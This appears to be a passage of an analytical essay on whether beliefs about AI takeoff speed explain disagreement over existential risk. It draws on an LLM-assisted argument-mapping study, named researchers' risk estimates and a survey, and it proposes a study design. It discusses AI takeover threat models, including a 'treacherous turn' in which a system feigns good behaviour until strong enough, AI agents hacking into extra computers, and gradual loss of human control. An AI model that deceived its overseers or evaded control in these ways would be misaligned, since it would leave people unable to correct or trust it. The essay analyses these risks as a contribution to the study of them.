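For each conflicting pair, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other. They classed a clash as derivative if settling another clash would remove it, and as a root otherwise. They found 12,761 roots. In the average pair, 40.1% of the roots were causal claims, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% current facts, 11.1% value judgements and 4.0% definitions. Speakers clashed over forecasts much more often than their 10.7% share of the premises would suggest, and over current facts about half as often as expected.

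These categories do not correspond to takeoff speed and the beliefs that tend to accompany it. A causal claim might be about whether training instils good behaviour or whether competition makes companies careless, and a forecast might be about takeoff speed or what regulators will do. The 25.7% is therefore not an estimate of how much disagreement comes from takeoff speed.

To decide what counted as a root, two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately judged whether one clash would remain if the speakers resolved another. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. On existential risk, both of the first two models matched the final decision in 72.5% of cases, and neither did in 1%. Two doctoral students checked the earlier extraction of arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. They did not check the judgements about roots, so agreement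 between models is the main evidence for these.

### A gradual takeoff as the root of a disagreement

Koçak and colleagues give the example of Yann LeCun's disagreement with Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They used models to identify seven clashes between the two, three of which were root disagreements: whether capability would arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether society's record of finding countermeasures applies to disasters that allow no second chance.

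Four other clashes came from the root clash about gradual progress. They were about whether developers could make AI safe by adding protections step by step, whether they could guarantee its obedience, whether better systems would also be safer, and whether AI safety is more like improving a jet engine or building a perpetual motion machine. This looks like strong evidence that takeoff speed explains the disagreement, since agreeing on one forecast would apparently settle five of the seven clashes.

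The details make the result less convincing. LeCun relies on a gradual takeoff, because he expects developers to build AI as smart as a cat and add protections as they work their way up. But Yampolskiy's premise is that AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves and encounter malicious people, all of which could happen in a gradual takeoff. He also argues that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more, and a slower takeoff would not make that easier.

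Takeoff speed may be a crux for LeCun but not for Yampolskiy, who could keep most of his argument even if LeCun persuaded him that progress would be gradual. The models' summary of the root describes the dispute as whether AI's path is "gradual and manageable or inherently uncontrollable", which combines a claim about speed with one about control. The four other clashes in effect derive from both claims.

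The same method gave a very different result for the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The roots of their disagreement were whether arguments about existential risk make testable claims and whether the story of an AI system escaping control is coherent. Takeoff speed was not a root, even though Yudkowsky is among the best-known believers in a fast takeoff. The dispute was largely about what should count as evidence, as the worldview explanation would predict.

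Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good grounds for belief. For instance, the models classified the clash over testability as factual. So the totals probably understate how much differences in outlook contribute to the disagreement. The low share of value judgements is weak evidence about the size of that contribution, because a person's trust in long arguments is not a moral value.

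### Reasons that people give and reasons that move them

Koçak and colleagues analysed only the reasons people expressed, which they caution may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. A podcast guest has reason to choose arguments that are easy to explain or likely to persuade, and the host's questions also affect which arguments come up. Participants in the institute's debate said it would affect them strongly if their peers changed their minds, but a podcast guest is unlikely to offer "my colleagues think so" as a premise.

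The method can also make a person's beliefs look more closely connected than they are. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection rested on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. The models filled in these premises under the assumption that the speaker meant to argue coherently. If a guest picked up a belief in fast takeoff and a fear of misaligned AI from the same colleagues, without deriving one from the other, a model may add a premise connecting the two and report the fear as a consequence of the belief about speed.

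The models also grouped the arguments on each side by the causal story behind them. The most common pessimistic story, with 14 arguments from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Another, with 11 arguments, was that technology would outpace human oversight. Among optimists, 10 arguments were that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and 6 were that AI would lack dangerous drives because, unlike animals, it is designed rather than evolved. Arguments about agency and timelines were therefore at least as prominent as arguments about the speed of takeoff.

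Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute as one between design and emergence, or whether the makers of AI can anticipate what it will do. This difference could be a common cause of views on takeoff speed and risk, because a person who thinks that abilities and goals emerge unpredictably from training has reason both to expect sudden jumps in capability and to fear that the resulting systems will misbehave. But Koçak and colleagues matched the optimists' stories to the pessimists' by their own judgement, and did not test whether speakers who believe in emergence hold both views.

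### Asking pessimists and moderates

Both studies compare worried people with unworried ones, as Field's survey mostly did. Koçak and colleagues recorded only whether a conclusion was optimistic or pessimistic, so someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and someone who put it at 90% could both count as pessimists. The institute's concerned group began with estimates from 4% to 65%, including at least two people above 50% and several moderates, but the main analysis treats them all as one side.

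A study of the gap between pessimists and moderates would recruit both from several organisations and ask them about the same outcome by the same date. The outcome should include a permanent loss of human control, since the institute's narrower definition would lead some pessimists to give low answers. The study would also have to define how takeoff is measured and when it starts. It might ask whether less than a year will pass between the full automation of AI research and AI that far exceeds the best people in every scientific field. Specifying a date for the automation would separate beliefs about takeoff speed from beliefs about when takeoff begins.

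Participants would then give the probability of a fast takeoff, and the probability of each companion belief given a fast takeoff and given a slow one. Takeoff and four companion beliefs can combine in 32 ways, so a complete description of one person's views would need 31 probabilities and 32 estimates of risk. These 63 numbers are too many for anyone to give carefully. Pairing takeoff with one companion belief at a time would reduce the total to 25, made up of the probability of a fast takeoff plus two conditional probabilities and four estimates of risk for each companion belief. At an hour per number, this would take 25 hours, less than the median concerned participant spent on the institute's project.

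The shorter version can't detect combinations of three or more beliefs that are especially dangerous together. But its answers can be checked for consistency, because each of the four pairings implies an overall risk estimate and these estimates should agree. An interviewer could show participants any conflict and ask them to resolve it.

If takeoff speed is the main source of disagreement, pessimists and moderates should answer like Alice and Bob. They should roughly agree on how risky a fast takeoff would be and on how risky a slow one would be, but disagree on how likely a fast takeoff is. If several separate premises matter, swapping any one belief between the two groups should close only part of the gap in their risk estimates, and a person's other probabilities should not depend much on takeoff speed.

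Researchers could test for a common cause by asking half the participants to suppose that a larger supply of chips had made takeoff fast, and the other half that a new learning method had. If only the second group became more pessimistic about generalization, a belief about intelligence would be a better explanation than speed. If pessimists and moderates gave very different estimates of risk even when they imagined the same takeoff, the same behaviour from AI systems and the same response from governments, the cause would have to be something the questions left out, perhaps a difference in worldview or a missing premise.

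Participants should answer alone before any discussion, because the institute's results suggest that they would take their peers' opinions seriously. Half should answer the takeoff questions first and half should answer them last, in case the order affects their answers. The interviewer should also repeat some questions a few weeks later to measure how noisy the answers are.

The institute's existing data could serve as a small pilot. Rosenberg and colleagues have released their data and analysis code, so an analyst could compare the concerned participants who started above 50% with those who started lower, both on the takeoff questions and on the others. Eleven people are too few to support firm conclusions, but their answers could show which questions are worth asking a larger group.

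## People whose views on speed and danger come apart

Some people have publicly said both how fast they expect takeoff to be and how dangerous they think it is. If takeoff speed explained most of the gap between pessimists and moderates, people who agree about speed should roughly agree about danger. Views that don't fit this pattern, such as expecting a slow but very dangerous takeoff, are useful because they can show that the prediction is wrong.

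Many well-known views fit the pattern that people who expect a faster takeoff see more danger. Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he calls estimates of a 50% or lower chance of doom "bafflingly over-optimistic". Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change and think people can control AI. Neither view helps separate the effect of speed from the effect of the beliefs that come with it.

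### Four combinations of speed and danger

Tom Davidson, who has studied takeoff at Open Philanthropy and then at the research group Forethought, is the clearest exception. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden ask what would happen if an AI company replaced each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume constant computing power, so all further progress comes from better software. They think there is about a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Because the AI would already match the best human experts at AI research at the start, they expect it to become significantly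 superhuman in many fields.

Davidson's risk estimate is nevertheless moderate. Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, he said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that the chance of an AI takeover by 2070 was about 20%. He meant a takeover in which AI systems collectively control the future, whatever people want.

The philosopher Will MacAskill holds a similar combination of views. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if computing power stops growing and AI doesn't improve its own software. But MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", and gives 1% to 40% as an example.

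| Combination | Person | Expected speed | Latest stated risk | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, pessimistic | Nate Soares | His institute expects superintelligence soon after human-level AI (capability, 2025) | More than 50% that humanity does not have ten years left (2026) | Training does not instil the intended goals, and developers cannot practise on weaker systems |
| Fast, moderate | Tom Davidson | About 60% that automated research would fit over three years of AI progress into one (capability, 2025) | About 20% for an AI takeover by 2070 (2023) | AI able to take over is likely to arrive soon, which leaves less time to prepare |
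| Fast, moderate | Will MacAskill | About a century of progress in a decade (technology in general, 2025) | 1% to 40% for an AI takeover, with no date (2025) | Many measures would each reduce the risk a little, and several are easy |
| Gradual, pessimistic | | | | |
| Gradual, moderate | Paul Christiano | The economy doubles in four years before it doubles in one (output, 2018) | 22% for an AI takeover (2023); a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, with no figure (2026) | Slightly weaker AI will come first, but misaligned systems could still take control by degrees |

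Soares puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% or more, Davidson at 20%, and Christiano at about 22%. Davidson's estimate is much closer to that of Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, than to that of Soares, who expects a fast one. At face value, this counts against takeoff speed as the main explanation for their disagreement.

Davidson and Soares may not agree about speed as closely as the table suggests. Davidson and Houlden call their own view intermediate, in contrast to those of Bostrom, who found a transition of days or weeks plausible, and Yudkowsky, who in 2013 allowed for anything from years to seconds. They estimate only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median scenario of *AI 2027*'s forecasters. Davidson therefore expects a faster takeoff than Christiano does, but a slower one than Yudkowsky does.

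Davidson and Christiano may also disagree less than they seem to, because they measure takeoff speed differently. Both forecasts would be right if an AI company made three years of progress in one year while the world economy was still partway through a four-year doubling.

Davidson's 20% could even be consistent with speed explaining his whole disagreement with pessimists. He and Houlden give about a 10% chance that ten or more years of progress would fit into four months. Suppose, for illustration, that he agreed with pessimists that the risk of an AI takeover is 90% if takeoff is that abrupt and 12% otherwise. His total would be about 20%, and he would differ from them only about how likely each speed is. His remarks to 80,000 Hours partly support this reading. He said that if developers had a few years with systems that occasionally hacked into extra computers, they could notice and curb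 it, but that if AI went from notably below human ability to superhuman in a single year, the risks would be "a lot more intense".

Davidson's risk figure also covers a different outcome from Soares's. People could survive an AI takeover, and Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that literal extinction would follow only about a quarter of the time. On that guess, Davidson's 20% would imply about a 5% chance of extinction, which widens the gap between him and Soares. But his figure leaves out a seizure of power by people who control AI, which he ranks second in importance only to an AI takeover in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He describes a head of state who insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and who can then ignore courts and protesters because no soldier has to agree. Solving alignment would not prevent this, since the robots would be doing what their owner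 wanted. Someone who expects a few companies or officials to control very powerful AI could be a moderate about misaligned AI and still think the overall danger is much higher.

### The empty row

There is no clear case of a prominent person who forecasts a gradual takeoff and also thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. Max Harms comes close in his defence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but his claim there is about what would happen if takeoff were gradual, not a forecast that it will be.

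David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, also does not quite fit this group. He argues that even if every AI system does as it is told, humanity faces a high risk of gradually losing control as AI makes people economically unnecessary, weakens their political influence and shapes more of their culture. "Gradually" here describes how people lose control, and AI itself could improve quickly or slowly while that happens.

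If no pessimists expect a slow takeoff, then expecting a fast one may be necessary for pessimism, though Davidson's case shows that it isn't sufficient. Collier made a similar point in criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that near-certainty of extinction requires something like a rapid takeoff. But finding no examples among a handful of famous people is weak evidence that hardly anyone holds this combination of views.

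### A few prominent people

The people in the table are there because they have written at length about takeoff, which most people who worry about AI have not done. Davidson studies takeoff professionally, and he may have found reasons to separate speed from danger that wouldn't occur to someone who picked up both beliefs together. Prominent exceptions like these show that a person can hold one belief without the other, but we can't tell from them how many people do.

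In a February 2026 survey, 59 people who work on existential risk gave the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only 0.25 in magnitude. Expected dates therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The respondents had all attended the same invitation-only meeting, so they may have had more beliefs in common than people in the field as a whole. This could weaken the correlation, and noisy answers would weaken it further. Even so, the results suggest that people with similar timelines can disagree widely about danger. The same may be true of people with similar views on takeoff speed, which the survey did not cover.

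The estimates are also rough. Davidson said he had spent a morning on his original figure, and his 20% was what he thought he would say if he repeated the exercise. One blogger multiplied the probabilities of eleven claims to get a risk of 37.5%, then lowered it to 3.38% to allow for possible biases. A year later the blogger published a figure of 17.42%, partly because some of the probabilities had changed, but more fundamentally because the blogger now thought the adjustment had been a mistake. Someone comparing the two published figures might attribute the fivefold increase to a new belief about AI, when much of it came from a change in method.

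Soares's estimate is also far enough from Davidson's and Christiano's that imprecision alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. If Davidson and Christiano were each off by ten points, they would still be well below Soares. The similarity between Davidson's 20% and Christiano's 22% is less reliable evidence. Many moderates give figures between 10% and 25%, and two people who know their colleagues' estimates could arrive at similar numbers for different reasons.

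### People who changed their minds

Changes of mind are a different kind of evidence, because a person who revises one belief keeps most of her other habits and assumptions. If her view of takeoff speed drove her risk estimate, the estimate should change when that view does.

Davidson's estimate roughly doubled within a year, from a little above 10% to about 20%. He gave two reasons: AI capable of taking over now seemed more likely to exist by 2070, and it seemed pretty likely to arrive within twenty years, which would leave less time to prepare. Both reasons concern when such AI will arrive. Because a probability above 50% cannot double, the first reason could explain the whole increase only if he had previously put the chance of such AI by 2070 below 50%. Otherwise, some of the increase must have come from the second reason or from something he did not mention.

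His forecast of takeoff appears to have changed less. In 2023 he called a thousandfold improvement in AI within a year a fairly conservative default once AI could do all the research at a leading company, unless people made a deliberate effort to slow down. Two years later he and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that software alone would produce at least three years' worth of progress within a year. They estimated that the computing power used to develop AI, adjusted for better software, had recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is also a thousandfold gain. The two measures are not identical, but his view of speed seems to have stayed fairly steady over a period in which his estimate of the danger doubled.

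Yudkowsky has changed his main example of an AI takeover, but he is no less pessimistic. In his published 2021 debate with Christiano, he expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. In 2025 he and Soares built their takeover story around an AI system that cannot improve itself much. His forecast may not have changed, since he was already complaining in 2021 that readers treated a single illustrative scenario as the basis of his whole outlook.

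Some of his reasons in that debate for pessimism about alignment and institutions don't depend on takeoff speed. He imagined an early AI system that partly understands its situation and avoids doing things its operators would object to. He thought the operators would most likely be pleased with how well it behaved. If they were alarmed instead, they would stop and try to align it, they would fail, and somebody else would go ahead. He also pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when regulators moved slowly and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories, as a sign of how governments would respond to alarming AI. He noted that this remark was not specifically about fast or slow takeoff.

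Other people have changed their estimates for reasons other than takeoff, like the participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate who halved his largely because of his view of institutions. Christiano could have been the most informative case, since he is the best-known gradualist and sounded more alarmed in 2026 than his 22% would suggest. But he gave no new figure, and in 2023 he had also given a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His 2026 warning was about loss of control, which is closer to the narrower outcome covered by the 22%. A reader who compared the warning with the 46% could easily see a change that had not happened, or miss one that had.

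### How the arguments shifted

A larger change took place across the field in the years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as people who worried about AI came to rely less on the idea of a sudden jump. Adamczewski traced this change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which he wrote while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford.

He found that Bostrom's book focused on alignment, assumed that superintelligence would probably emerge through a discontinuous jump, and concluded that existential catastrophe was likely. The jump supported this conclusion because it would let one AI system get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else and would prevent people from solving alignment by trial and error. It also made a "treacherous turn" likely, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Without a jump, people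 would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace argued that, even with gradual progress, human values will eventually lose their influence if companies deploy advanced AI widely before anyone has solved alignment. Other writers focused on dangers that require neither a sudden jump in capabilities nor misaligned AI, such as misuse by malicious people, a greater chance of war between major powers, and competition that erodes what people value.

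Concern about AI therefore outlasted its main supporting argument. If takeoff speed had been the only reason for worry, more people should have stopped worrying. But Adamczewski's account also partly supports the view that speed matters. He writes that the newer dangers are rarely existential in scale, and that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided whether the harms they described were existential. People who stopped expecting a jump often stayed concerned but no longer concluded that catastrophe was likely. The change in belief about speed could have lowered many risk estimates without making anyone a sceptic. Adamczewski reports no estimates that would settle this, though at least one participant in the debates at the time had the impression that researchers grew more optimistic as more of them accepted a continuous takeoff.

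Readers discussing Adamczewski's account online suggested other interpretations. One thought the field's boundaries had moved. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but the community that worried about AI did not yet include them. If so, the average view in the field could shift, without anyone changing their mind, towards arguments that don't depend on a jump. Another reader suspected that many people whose arguments relied on a jump had always thought it less than 50% likely and prepared for it because the stakes were so high. Learning that a jump was unlikely would have changed little for them.

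The old and new arguments also overlap. A reader noted that fears of an arms race, which Adamczewski treats as recent, make most sense if governments expect sudden progress to reward whoever gets there first. One early worry, that an AI system that rewrites itself might not keep its original goals, does not depend on sudden growth.

One reader disagreed about how slow a takeoff must be to be safe. He was confident that 200 years would be enough, but less sure the shorter the takeoff. He imagined decades of worsening accidents, in which aligned systems are much less powerful than unsafe ones and people can't resist tinkering with the unsafe ones. Some countries ban the research, while others speed it up because they think smarter systems will help solve alignment. The accidents grow until one is existential. This is a coherent argument for pessimism about a gradual takeoff, though he offered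 it as a passing thought and gave no probability. It depends mostly on generalization and institutions, because the extra decades help only if people learn from accidents and act on what they learn.

### The evidence of 2026

New evidence about how much AI contributes to its own development might show whether the camps disagree about risk because they disagree about speed. If they do, shared evidence about speed should bring their views on risk closer together.

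In early 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts after new results from METR, which measures the tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take skilled people. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had estimated that this task length was doubling about every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because newer models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. The revision mainly concerns how soon AI will be able to automate its own development, and has much less bearing on how quickly AI would improve after that.

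Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research its models do, is open to the same objection. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would at first multiply the pace of software progress by between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Progress would then keep accelerating if each improvement in software added more research capacity than the next one required, which they express as a number, *r*, above one. If *r* is below one, progress slows down again. They put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give about a 60% chance that it is above one. A company could therefore automate all its research and still see the acceleration fade.

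The eventual size of the explosion also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden guess that between 6 and 16 years' worth of progress would remain, and say that this figure is especially uncertain. People who agree about how much research AI does could still disagree about *r* and the limits, and therefore about takeoff.

Even good evidence about speed might not bring risk estimates together. The invented pessimist and moderate gave an 80% and a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, and a 90% and a 30% chance that trained behaviour would fail to carry over. Suppose both see evidence that is four times as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it will be slow. The pessimist's probability of a fast takeoff rises to 94% and the moderate's to 50%, which narrows the gap between them from 60 points to 44. But the pessimist's risk estimate rises from 69.2%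 to 78.2% and the moderate's from 12.7% to 20.7%, so the gap in risk grows by a point. Measured in odds, it shrinks slightly, from about fifteenfold to fourteenfold. If conclusive evidence made both certain of a fast takeoff, their risk estimates would be 82% and 34%, and the remaining 48-point gap would come from their views on generalization.

The public estimates from 2026 are too sparse for even this comparison, because few people have answered the same question before and after the new evidence. Hinton comes closest to having a series of estimates, but the gap between the estimate he would give governments and the one he said he actually believed is larger than any change the evidence about AI-assisted research would be likely to cause. The available figures don't show that pessimists and moderates have converged, but they would be unlikely to show it even if it had happened.

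The year's incidents with AI agents complicate the comparison further, because one event can change several beliefs at once. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly evidence about agency and institutions, but a moderate surprised that hundreds of agents could work together on it might also have concluded that AI was closer to automating complex research, and so expected a faster takeoff.

We could not tell from her new risk estimate which lesson she had drawn. The invented moderate reaches 20.7% if she only raises her probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 50%, or if she only raises the chance that trained behaviour will fail from 30% to 56%. Evidence that *r* is below one should reassure her in the first case but much less in the second, where she would want to see tests of how AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations.
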